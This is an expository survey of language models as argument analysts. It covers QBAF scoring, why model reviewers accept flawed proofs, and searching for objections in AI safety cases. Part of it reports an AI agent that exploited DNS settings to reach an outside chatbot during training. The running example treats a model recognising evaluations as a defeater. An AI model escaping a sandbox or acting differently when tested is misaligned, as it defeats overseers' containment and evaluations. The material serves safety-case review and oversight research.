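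Even so, there is little reason to have a model do this calculation when PyArg can do it exactly. The benchmark suggests using the model to translate arguments into a formal theory that software can then evaluate. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 99.2 percent of the time when it turned a description in English into an ASPIC+ theory. The descriptions came from templates that made clear which premises were open to dispute and which rules had exceptions. Ordinary prose rarely makes this clear, so the figure would be lower for a real essay.

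Models are also good at proposing changes to a graph. At its medium setting, Gemini solved 98.3 percent of the problems that required making a surviving claim fail, and 90.8 percent of those that required rescuing a claim under attack. The benchmark's software applied each change and recomputed the result. A developer could ask a model which reply to U would let C2 survive, add the reply to the graph and run the solver. The solver would confirm that a reply like R saves C2 if it is true and outranks U, but somebody would still have to run the blind trial.

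### Graphs with numerical strengths

Accepted, defeated and undecided are coarse categories, and the outcome of many arguments depends on which side has the stronger case. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF, gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1, then adjusts it for the arguments that support or attack it. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) makes this adjustment with DF-QuAD, a widely used formula.

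First, it combines the strengths of all the attackers into one number, a, and those of all the supporters into another, s:

```
combined = 1 - (1 - v1) x (1 - v2) x ... x (1 - vn)
           (0 if there are none)
```

For two arguments this is the same as Yanal's formula, x + y − xy. Then it moves the base score, b, towards 1 or 0:

```
if s is greater than a:   strength = b + (1 - b) x (s - a)
otherwise:                strength = b - b x (a - s)
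```

Freedman and colleagues built systems called ArgLLMs, in which a language model writes one argument for a claim and one against it. In the larger version, the model also writes an argument for and against each of those. It then rates each argument from 0 to 100 percent. The formula computes the strength of the claim, and the system calls the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

Suppose C2 starts at a neutral 0.5, and the argument from the test results supports it with a base score of 0.8. Objection U, with a base score of 0.5, is that customers will make kinds of harmful request that the evaluation left out. QBAFs have no way to attack a link, so U attacks the argument from the test results itself. The table shows what happens when the model changes only its score for U.

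| Score for U | Argument from the test results | C2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64 | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.64 − 0.5) = 0.57 | True |
| 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.40) = 0.45 | False |

The verdict flips when U's score passes 0.375. A model or a person asked how convincing U is could plausibly give a number on either side of that.

Freedman and colleagues present this sensitivity as a benefit, because it lets users correct mistakes. In one of their examples, an ArgLLM wrongly rejected a claim until a user noticed fallacious reasoning in the opposing argument and cut its score from 0.9 to 0.5. But a user who merely dislikes a verdict can change it just as easily. Freedman and colleagues also prove that under DF-QuAD, raising an attacker's score can never strengthen the claim it attacks, though the change may have no effect. If one attacker has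 a score of 1, the combined attack is 1 whatever the other attackers' scores are.

DF-QuAD counts two arguments separately even when they make the same point. If the model wrote the objection about customers twice in different words, the combined attack would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. With U at 0.2, C2 would then fall from 0.57 to about 0.45, and the verdict would change without any new objection. Merging repeated claims, as Pirozelli and colleagues do when they build graphs, is therefore essential before scoring.

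Joint premises cause the opposite problem, because the formula treats every supporter as an independent reason. If P1 scores 0.9 and P2 scores 0, their combined support is still 0.9, and C1 rises from 0.5 to 0.95. But if this model never passed the evaluation, P1 gives no support to C1.

ArgLLMs were about as accurate as models asked directly or told to reason step by step, but much of their accuracy came from the model's initial opinion of the claim. On medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85 percent of the time when asked directly. As an ArgLLM with one argument on each side, it was right 83 percent of the time when it supplied its own confidence in the claim as the base score, and 74 percent when the claim started at a neutral 0.5. Most of the other models, all from 2024 or earlier, also did worse with the neutral start. In an example about whether Spain once banned Kepler's works, the supporting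 argument scored 0.85, the opposing one 0.70, and the claim ended at 0.75. By the formula, the claim must have started at about 0.71, so the two arguments together raised its score by only about 0.04.

The strengths are not probabilities either, so a strength of 0.57 for C2 doesn't mean there is a 57 percent chance that the model will refuse harmful requests. The numbers depend on the formula used. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which calls its strengths comparison scores, uses a formula that gives an argument with no supporters or attackers a strength of 0.71 if its base score is 0.9, and 0.5 if its base score is 0. DF-QuAD would leave both scores unchanged.

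Bąba and Chudziak criticise ArgLLMs because nothing checks the base scores, or whether an argument labelled as support really is support. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) tries to improve the scores by training the model that assigns them, partly on whether the resulting verdicts are correct. That could make the verdicts more accurate, but the model could also learn scores that produce the right verdict for the wrong reasons, since the training rewards the overall result.

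### Glassbox and the limits of a map

*Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat system that shows an argument map beside each answer. The map takes one of four forms: a QBAF, a Bayesian network, a set of formulas linked by rules of logic, or a Toulmin-style diagram with grounds and a warrant. Before the system shows a map, several language models vote on whether to accept it. At the medium setting, three models vote and the system tries up to two rounds of repair. If every repair fails, the user still sees the last map.

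In the demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth peer-review request in one month. Two of the three judges reject the first map because its two supporting arguments aren't connected to the claim, but the third passes it. A validator catches this kind of fault every time, in about a millisecond. In the repaired map, the claim that the researcher should accept is at 40 percent. The researcher thinks the score for the argument about free time is too low and raises it from 0.60 to 0.90, which brings the claim to 52 percent. The model then accepts the edit and drops an objection about other commitments, which brings the claim to 63 percent.

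Nowak and colleagues tested the maps with two models on three benchmarks, with the judges switched off. Accuracy mostly stayed within a few points of ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The largest loss was about 5 points, for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on questions that need several facts, and the largest gain was 3 points, for Claude Haiku 5.5 on very hard multiple-choice questions. Nowak and colleagues have not yet compared the judges with human raters or tested whether the maps help people notice mistakes.

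They also warn that a map shows the model's stated reasoning, not its internal computation. A model may favour declining the review for a reason that appears nowhere in the map, and deleting every listed objection would not reveal it. ArgLLMs partly avoid this problem because the formula computes the verdict from the graph alone. But the model still produces the scores internally, so a user can see that a score of 0.5 for U turned the verdict against C2, but not why the model chose 0.5.

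## Why do unsound steps get accepted in long arguments?

A language model asked to find faults in a long argument often accepts it despite a bad step. The surrounding text can make the step look right. The model may also accept a false claim that it doesn't recognise, fill in a missing step without identifying the gap, or judge its own work too leniently. The evidence is good for the first three causes and mixed for leniency.

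Most of this evidence comes from mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose. Every step in a proof should be valid, so one bad step can leave the conclusion unproven, and experts can usually agree on whether a proof works.

### How many flawed proofs get through

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could check 888 proofs that other language models had written, mostly for university-level problems. Experts with PhD-level training judged each proof and located the errors. The last column below counts a rejection only if the model's explanation also agreed with the experts'.

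| Reviewer | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

If half the proofs in a set were flawed, these rates imply that 39 percent of the proofs Opus 4.8 accepted would be flawed, and 25 percent of those GPT-5.5 accepted. The test proofs were harder to check than average, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which an earlier checking model had wavered. Newer models have also replaced all four.

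GPT-5.5's skill at writing proofs only partly carried over to checking them. In a companion test where it wrote proofs, 2 of its 94 failed attempts had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument or a wrong reference to an earlier step. But 25 of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted as a reviewer had structural errors.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them in 48 ways, so they knew exactly where the errors were. They then had models grade the results from 0 to 7. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, two human experts agreed at 0.76. No model's agreement with the human grades reached 0.70, even when it was given a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best score was 0.53. Several models were too generous.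 With one standard prompt, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.35 points too many on average and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash was slightly too harsh.

Unsound steps still get accepted with newer models. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, a checking tool that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints OpenAI had released. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after revision, so a flawed step doesn't always mean a false conclusion.

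### Plausible surroundings

When a proof contains one false claim in the middle, every later step can still be valid, so a reviewer that checks whether each sentence follows from the one before will find nothing wrong after that claim. Nearly all of the text will be good mathematics, and *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that such an error can be completely invisible on the surface. Belief bias probably makes the error even harder to catch when people already accept the conclusion.

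*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that combined inequalities in an invalid way. GPT-OSS-120B, reviewing the proof with a general prompt, repeated the invalid reasoning in its own analysis and approved the proof. The same model caught the error when a different prompt told it to identify each claim, list the premises the claim depends on, and check that the claim follows from them. The model could evidently detect the error, but the general prompt had not made it check that step separately. This fits the finding by Arkoudas and Batzoglou, described earlier, that models reject faulty steps in isolation after writing them into their own proofs.

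### A false lemma taken on trust

A lemma is an auxiliary claim that a proof relies on. Checking inferences alone won't expose a false one.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) discusses a proof by Aletheia, a research system from Google DeepMind. The proof uses the Euler characteristic, a number found by counting a shape's corners, edges, faces and so on with alternating signs. If one finite shape covers another exactly twice, its Euler characteristic is double the other's. The proof states this rule for a wider class that includes infinite shapes, where it can fail. The false rule implies that a certain quantity is 0, but a separate, correct argument shows that it is 1 or −1. The proof treats this as a contradiction and draws its conclusion from it.

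Three of the review methods that Sun tried repeatedly accepted this proof. Sun's explanation is that the model didn't know this area well and the lemma was written like a standard theorem. The lemma is also close to a true one, which would make the error harder to spot.

Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, however. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that nearly every leading model, when used as a judge, gave 0.9 out of 1 to "proofs" of a false statement. The proofs relied on the invented claim that the polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, which standard algebra textbooks show to be false. The assignment had asked for a proof of the false statement, and the judges rewarded answers that supplied one. In another problem with a false premise, they marked down solvers who had correctly found a counterexample.

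A reviewer asked to "check this proof" may assume that the claim is true. Liu advises people who ask a model to solve a problem to write "prove or disprove" if the statement may be false. Requests for review could use the same wording.

### A gap silently filled

Reviewers also accept incomplete arguments when they fill in the missing steps themselves. In another of Naik and colleagues' examples, GPT-OSS-120B reviewed a proof by cases that left some cases out. It invented the missing justification and accepted the proof without reporting the gap. Naik and colleagues found both this fault and the uncritical repetition of bad reasoning in all the models they examined.

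Filling gaps helps a model draft a graph, since that is how it finds implicit premises. In a review, though, filling gaps hides the difference between what the author proved and what the model could have proved for the author. A more capable model may be worse in this respect, because it can fill larger gaps.

One of Naik and colleagues' prompts, "Proof Repair", makes use of this habit by telling the model to try to repair the proof, and to mark the original as incorrect if it needed any repair. With twelve prompts, each aimed at a different kind of fault, GPT-OSS-120B correctly identified 137 of 140 known errors. With only the strictest prompt, "Extreme Skeptic", it identified 108. These figures somewhat overstate how well the prompts work, because an automated search had refined the prompts on the same 140 proofs. Some of the prompts also led the model to reject many correct proofs, up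 to 37.3 percent.

In an argument graph, the reviewer can add the missing justification as an implicit premise and mark it as an addition, so that a person can decide whether the author is entitled to assume it.

### Does a model go easy on its own work?

A model may accept unsound steps when checking a proof because it has the same reasoning habits as the model that wrote it. *QED* (2026) suggests this explanation after describing a proof-writing system that at first used one model both to write and to check proofs. The check often missed subtle flaws, even when it ran in a separate session with no memory of the writing. This observation comes from building the system, without a controlled comparison.

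Studies outside proof-writing have compared how models judge their own answers with how they judge others'. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models answering questions about medical images accepted their own answers more readily than other models' answers, and that on average this preference was stronger when the answers were wrong. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that larger models were better judges overall but lost more accuracy when their own answer was wrong and a better one was available. In mathematics, *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models judged proofs almost as well as people did but may have done worse on their own solutions.

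Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested models for leniency on proofs that software could check conclusively. They wrote a very small formal language in which each step of a proof names the rule it uses, and collected 300 short proofs in it, half of them wrong. The models had to judge whether each proof was correct and, if it was wrong, find the first error. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94 percent. GPT-4o scored 23 percent, or 51 percent if only the verdict counted, about the same as guessing.

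Language models had written most of the proofs, so some reviewers were marking their own. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compared how often Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 accepted their own wrong proofs and each other's:

| Reviewer | Change in false acceptance on its own wrong proofs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 points lower | 0.65 |
| o3 | 33 points higher | 0.066 |

The paper concludes that there is no compelling evidence of bias. That is a fair reading of Gemini's result, but o3's is more worrying. If o3 had no bias, a result this extreme would still occur about 7 percent of the time, so it could be chance. But 33 points is a large difference, and the sample was too small to rule out a bias that large. o3's mistakes may also be harder to spot than Gemini's. The formal language probably makes reviewers less lenient too, since they have little room to be charitable about a step that must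 name its rule.

Using a different model as the reviewer is a cheap precaution, although two models can still share a blind spot.

### Writing out every step

Sun's method tries to prevent false acceptance by having the reviewing model write out each step in more detail and state where everything in it comes from, instead of looking for errors.

1. The model splits the proof into small steps, each with one new claim.
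2. It expands each step, keeping the author's route to the same claim. It lists the statements the step takes from the proof itself, the facts it takes from outside, and any routine background such as basic algebra.
3. It gives each outside fact a proof or a precise source, and notes why the fact applies here.
4. It marks the step "verified" if everything has support, and "flawed" only if it can state exactly what is false or doesn't follow. Otherwise the step stays "open".
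5. It re-examines any flaw to see whether the objection is only about wording or convention. If so, the step goes back to "open".
6. It accepts the proof if every step is verified. It rejects the proof after confirming a flaw, or after five rounds in a row without progress.

The standard proof that the square root of 2 is irrational includes the step "a² is even, so a is even." This step relies on two statements from the proof, that a is a whole number and that a² is even. It also relies on a fact from outside the proof, that any whole number with an even square is itself even. This fact is true and easy to prove, but it is not stated in the step.

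Writing the step out exposes gaps because the reviewer can no longer accept it just because nothing looks wrong. The false lemma about Euler characteristics becomes a separate entry that needs a source, and no good source exists. The instructions also forbid replacing the author's inference with a different proof, so the reviewer can't repair the argument. Any statement the reviewer takes from the proof must still apply at that step, which catches an assumption made for one case and used in another.

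The model can still make mistakes, such as citing a real theorem whose conditions don't hold. No software checks its lists, and Sun notes that the method doesn't recheck steps already marked as verified.

### What 21 proofs can show

Sun tested the method on 21 proofs from First Proof, a challenge built from mathematicians' current research. Experts had found 11 valid and 10 flawed. To succeed on a flawed proof, a method had to reject it and identify a faulty step. The table gives averages over three runs.

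| Method | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Good proofs passed (of 11) | Total correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, GPT-5.4 | 7.67 | 8.33 | 16 |
| Whole proof, Codex 5.4 with strict instructions | 8 | 7.33 | 15.33 |
| One sentence at a time, Codex 5.4 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Written-out steps, Codex 5.4 | 10 | 8 | 18 |

Sun says in the introduction that the standard whole-proof review caught 8 of the 10 flawed proofs, which matches the Codex row exactly but the GPT-5.4 row only after rounding. Sun also says that the new method significantly outperformed all the others, but the sentence-by-sentence review tied with it, catching one fewer flawed proof and passing one more good one. Much of the improvement may therefore come just from checking proofs in small pieces.

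Ten flawed proofs are too few to show that the method catches every flawed proof. A method that catches 80 percent of them would still catch all ten in about one test out of nine. The method gave the same verdicts in all three runs, but repeating a test on the same proofs doesn't make the sample larger.

However, Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right with a single prompt asking it to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that its training included public discussion of these proofs. If so, the test can't show that writing out the steps is necessary.

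The method rejected three good proofs because they left premises unstated. One assumed that a certain group was linear, meaning that matrices can represent it, which specialists in that area take for granted. The other two, both answers to the same problem, divided by numbers that the stated conditions allowed to be zero, though in practice experts assume that they are positive. The reviewer correctly identified these implicit premises but mistakenly treated their omission as fatal, when an expert reader would have supplied them without comment.

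### Twenty steps at 95 percent

Suppose an argument has 20 steps and a reviewer judges each one correctly 95 percent of the time. If the reviewer's errors are independent, the chance of judging all 20 steps correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent.

Some of those errors would be false alarms. If one of the 20 steps is flawed, the reviewer has a 5 percent chance of missing it, but a 62 percent chance of flagging at least one of the 19 good steps. A reviewer that rejects any argument with a flagged step would therefore reject most long arguments, good or bad. To pass more good arguments, it has to accept some steps it has flagged, and some of those will be flawed.

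In practice, the errors are often not independent. The steps of one proof usually belong to the same area of mathematics, so a reviewer that misunderstands the area is likely to misjudge several of them. It may also accept a false claim and then rely on it when judging later steps. With the same 95 percent average, the chance that an argument has no errors could be as high as 95 percent if all the errors were in a few arguments, or as low as zero if every argument contained one.

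Repeated checks are also less useful when they aren't independent. Kong and colleagues trained a reviewer that rejected 77.0 percent of invalid proofs and accepted 81.4 percent of valid ones. They then ran it eight times on each proof and accepted only proofs that passed every time. Eight independent runs would have rejected nearly all the invalid proofs but accepted only 19 percent of the valid ones. The actual runs mostly made the same mistakes, so together they rejected 85.0 percent of the invalid proofs and accepted 79.4 percent of the valid ones.

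Liu describes a more extreme case, an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify then found one that affected three places, although it ran on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of the twelve rounds had an independent one-in-four chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it only about 3 percent of the time. Liu belongs to the group that presents OSVerify and may have picked a striking case, but the case suggests that a different procedure can help more than another round of the same one.

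### Strict reviewers and pedantic ones

Making a reviewer stricter reduces false acceptance but usually causes more false alarms. When Naik and colleagues used a prompt that required strict step-by-step evaluation, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected many correct ones. The average of GPT-5.2's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on flawed proofs fell by 27.3 percent. Naik and colleagues suggest that a reviewer working step by step may miss how a proof's overall structure resolves an apparent local problem. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, such as by objecting to a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation.

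*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) told its human judges to forgive small, easily fixed calculation errors and skipped steps that follow without much work. It told them to fail a proof that called a step trivial when it wasn't obviously so, or that relied on a theorem nobody could quickly find online. A reviewing model could apply the same test, judging how much work a gap would take to repair before deciding whether it matters.

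In OSVerify, one model proposes as many possible errors as it can, and a second judges each as not real, minor or substantial. This division helps because models are better at confirming an error than at finding it. Liu reports how many flawed proofs each method caught while rejecting at most 5 percent of the good ones. The tests used GPT-OSS-120B, a weak model chosen deliberately to imitate problems at the edge of a model's ability.

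| Method | Putnam competition proofs | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 reviews | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |

The single review scored zero in these cases because it could stay under the limit on false alarms only by accepting every proof. Even OSVerify missed 42 percent of the flawed research-level proofs, so the limit lets many flawed proofs through. It may still be worthwhile, because people who receive too many false alarms tend to stop reading them carefully.

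### Arguments outside mathematics

The same causes probably apply in policy papers and safety arguments, which leave even more unstated. They are harder to measure there because experts would first have to agree on which steps are flawed. Naik and colleagues suggest adapting their approach to law and finance but have not tried it.

Writing out the steps still works as a procedure. In the developer's step from C1 (refusal in the evaluation) to C2 (refusal in deployment), C1 is the only support that comes from the argument itself. The step also needs two outside facts, P3 (the model will respond as it did in the evaluation) and P4 (the evaluation included every kind of harmful request that customers will make). Neither has a source, so the step stays open. Sun's method would eventually reject the argument for this, which is too harsh for a defeasible step. It would be better to keep the step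 in the graph and attach P3 and P4 to it as missing facts.

A long defeasible argument can give little support to its conclusion even when a reviewer has correctly labeled every step a "good reason." If each of 20 steps leads from true premises to a true conclusion 95 percent of the time, the whole chain holds only 36 percent of the time. The author can strengthen the argument by shortening the chain or finding independent reasons for the later claims.

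## Can a model find the objections that the authors missed?

A language model can suggest objections that the authors missed, and a list of common kinds of objection gives it more possibilities to consider. But some of its suggestions will be vague or mistaken, and no check can show that it has found every objection.

### Why software can't report a missing objection

A reviewer who reads every node and link in the graph will at least come across each bad link, invalid step and false premise, but won't come across an objection that nobody added. If the developer had never thought of U (this model can tell when someone is evaluating it), a validator would have nothing to flag.

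The calculation of which claims survive makes this worse, because leaving out U changes C2 from defeated to accepted. Authors who record fewer objections get a better result, even if they omitted the others by accident.

A validator could require at least one objection to every defeasible step, but an objection as vague as "unless something goes wrong" would satisfy that rule as well as U does.

### Safety cases

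Engineers who certify aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants have long faced this problem. They write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The wider term "assurance case" also covers arguments about security and reliability. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLMs as Judges* that a safety case for air traffic control may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers may spend so much effort working out what the argument is that they comment mainly on its presentation.

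A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in a safety case. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) links several aviation incidents partly to flawed safety cases, citing the inquiry into the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan.

Safety cases are now part of the debate about overseeing AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use them when deciding whether to deploy a system, and that regulators use them to assess compliance. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described four kinds of protection: alignment (making a model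 behave as its developers intend), sandboxing (restricting what it can reach), safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. A model and its safeguards must also pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The same report describes an incident that shows how easily people can overlook a defeater. On 20 September, an AI agent working on a training task that involved searching used a flaw in the settings for DNS, the service that matches names to network addresses, to send questions to a chatbot outside the company. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and OpenAI later stopped the job. A safety case claiming that models in training can't reach the internet would have needed the defeater "unless the DNS settings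 let messages out", which is harder to think of before such an incident than after it.

### The developer's argument as a safety case

The most widely used diagram format for safety cases is the Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN. Its main elements are:

- **Goal:** a claim, drawn as a rectangle.
- **Strategy:** the reasoning that leads from smaller claims to a larger one, drawn as a parallelogram.
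- **Solution:** a piece of evidence, such as a test report, drawn as a circle.

Other elements hold context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond marks a goal or strategy as undeveloped, meaning that its authors still have to support it. Arrows run from a claim down to its support, the opposite direction from the graphs in earlier sections. An extension of GSN adds links for challenges. Here is the developer's argument in text form:

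```
G1 (C2)  This model will refuse harmful requests in deployment
  |
  v
S1       Argue from conduct in the evaluation to conduct
         in deployment
  |        ^
  |        |  challenges
  |        G5 (U)  This model can tell when someone is
  |                evaluating it   [undeveloped]
  v
G2 (C1)  This model refused the harmful requests in the evaluation
  |
  v
S2       Apply the rule about models that passed
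  |
  +--> G3 (P1)  Every model that passed refused the
  |             harmful requests --> Sn1  Grading records
  |
  +--> G4 (P2)  This model passed --> Sn2  Test report
```

U is an undercutter because it challenges the strategy S1, not the goals. U is also a claim, so it needs evidence, such as a transcript in which the model's output mentions being tested. U keeps its diamond until someone supplies such evidence.

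GSN helps reviewers find objections because S1 puts the step from C1 to C2 into words, while a plain graph shows it only as an arrow. A reviewer can then ask when arguing from one kind of conduct to the other would fail.

### What models found in four real cases

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could review published assurance cases for an infusion pump, a lane management system, part of the self-driving software Baidu Apollo, and an instant messaging server. They took four review criteria from the GSN standard:

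1. **Argument comprehension.** Can the reviewer trace each claim to its evidence?
2. **Well-formedness.** Are there structural faults, such as circular arguments or unsupported claims?
3. **Expressive sufficiency.** Is everything complete and clear enough to understand?
4. **Argument criticism and defeat.** Do the premises support the conclusion well enough, and what would defeat them?

The fourth criterion covers missing objections. The basic prompt explained GSN and the criterion, then gave the case as text. A second version told the model to list each issue, describe it and suggest a fix, and a third added an example of a human review. Running each prompt five times on four models produced 960 reviews.

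There is no public collection of expert reviews to compare them with, so one of the paper's co-authors rated all 960 from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), using guidelines agreed with a colleague. The table shows the average ratings on the fourth criterion for the prompt with the example.

| Model | Informative | Coherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 3.15 |
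| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 2.70 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.20 | 2.35 | 3.55 |

The models explained their objections very well, but the objections were only moderately useful. A reader who judges objections by how clearly they are explained would therefore overrate these. Three of the four models were also clearly more useful on well-formedness (DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 1.90), much of which a validator can check exactly.

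Asking for the issues step by step improved usefulness on the fourth criterion by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Adding the example made little further difference, and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse with it.

The models sometimes referred to elements that weren't in the case, and they overlooked some goals marked as undeveloped, the one kind of omission that GSN makes visible. In the infusion pump case, two different goals had the label G3, and Gemini reported that neither had any support, although the second had plenty. Models also criticised cases for relying on documents that the researchers had been unable to provide. A more capable model might handle duplicate labels better, but it would still need the documents.

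Some objections were too general to help much. One from DeepSeek-R1 was that the test logs for Baidu Apollo may not support the two claims that rely on them if the logs don't fully cover both design and operation. Yu and colleagues present this as an example of what the model can do. But the same objection fits almost any log used to support two claims, and the model didn't identify anything missing from these logs.

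Each model also gave the cases an overall grade, and these grades agreed about as often as they would by chance. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. So a model's grade is poor evidence of a safety case's quality. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may well do better.

### Searching by type

A model asked for "any objections" may return several versions of the same one. Giving it a list of objection types makes it look for other kinds. Gohar and colleagues built such a list from six safety arguments in ten papers, including their own work on small drones. They sorted the defeaters into seven categories and wrote most of the examples as exceptions beginning with "unless". The right-hand column below applies each category to the developer's argument.

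| Type | Drone example | "This model will refuse harmful requests in deployment, unless..." |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | Two one-minute flights are taken as proof that the battery will last eight minutes | the evaluation had too few requests to generalise from |
| Contextual | The wind is stronger than expected | customers write in a language the evaluation never used |
| Evidence validity | The wind tests left out turbulence | graders counted polite but helpful answers as refusals |
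| Requirements | The stated radio range may ignore trees and buildings | the company and its customers mean different things by "harmful" |
| Structural | The transmitter fails and has no backup | the refusals came from a separate filter that customers can switch off |
| Adversarial | Someone jams the radio | a customer splits a harmful request into ten innocent ones |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence defeats the obstacle avoidance | the model answers the same request differently on different days |

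U probably belongs under evidence validity, but it could also fit under context. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. The overlap doesn't matter much for a search, since finding U under both categories is better than missing it.

A prompt based on the list might read:

> For each type below, complete the sentence "C1 supports C2, unless ...". Name the evidence that would show whether the exception holds. If you find nothing specific, answer "none".

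The option to answer "none" is important because a model that has to give an objection every time will invent some. The developer's graph has four claims and one defeasible step, so asking about all seven types at each of them takes 35 questions.

Gohar and colleagues suggest that their taxonomy could help language models find objections, but they don't test it. They also warn that fixed categories may discourage people from thinking of new kinds of defeater. The same could happen to a model, so it makes sense to ask it for objections before showing it the categories.

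The list also contains a questionable example. Under "gambler's fallacy", it includes the argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that past results affect independent random events, such as the next spin of a roulette wheel. But a drone's failure rate is unknown, and 100 good flights are evidence about it. If the true rate were 3 percent per flight, 100 independent flights would all succeed only about 5 percent of the time. This evidence may be far too weak to prove the drone safe, but the inference is defeasible, not fallacious. A model following this example could raise false alarms by rejecting every argument from a good track record.

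Part of the "uncertainty" category covers unknown unknowns, such as "an unforeseen phenomenon" that confuses the drone's obstacle detection. This is a fair reminder to leave a margin for error, but the objection applies to every system, and no evidence could answer it.

### Critical questions

Another way to direct the search is to start from the kind of argument. Each argumentation scheme in Walton's catalogue comes with critical questions, the standard challenges to arguments of that kind. In the tweet about vaccines discussed earlier, the writer relied on Birx being in a position to know. The critical questions for that scheme are whether she is in such a position, whether she is honest, and whether she said what the writer claims. If the answer to any of these is no, the argument is weaker.

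The developer's step from C1 to C2 resembles an argument from analogy, because it treats deployment as similar to the evaluation. The usual questions for an analogy suggest three places to look:

- Do the two situations differ in a way that matters? U is one such difference.
- Is the claim true in the first situation? This leads back to C1 and the grading of refusals.
- Is there a similar case that turned out differently? Another model may have refused everything in its evaluation and then helped customers with harmful requests.

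Yuan and Kelly applied this approach to safety engineering in 2012, in work that Gohar and colleagues mention briefly. The approach can also turn part of the search for missing objections into a structural check. If an argument graph stores each critical question as a field to fill in, a validator can report the unanswered ones.

The check works only if the scheme is right. When a model invents a scheme, as Gemini sometimes did in Bąba and Chudziak's experiment, software has no questions to look up. Answering a good question also takes knowledge. Someone who asks whether evaluation and deployment differ will find U only if they know that a model might recognise a test.

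### Making an objection specific

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, complain that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work." They propose a form that asks what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when and where it applies, and how to deal with it. They derived the form from 46 papers and their own experience of building safety cases. A card for U might look like this:

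| Question | Entry for U |
|---|---|
| What? | The step from C1 to C2 fails if this model can tell when someone is evaluating it |
| Why? | The argument assumes that the model treats test requests and customers' requests alike |
| Who? | A language model proposed it, and an engineer who ran the evaluation reviewed it |
| When? | From the first evaluation onwards, with a new check after every update |
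| Where? | Test requests that look different from customers' requests |
| How? | Run a blind trial that mixes test requests with real ones; a small trial could miss a weak ability |

An objection like "the evaluation may be inadequate" would leave most of these rows blank, so filling in a card is a quick test of whether a model has found a specific problem.

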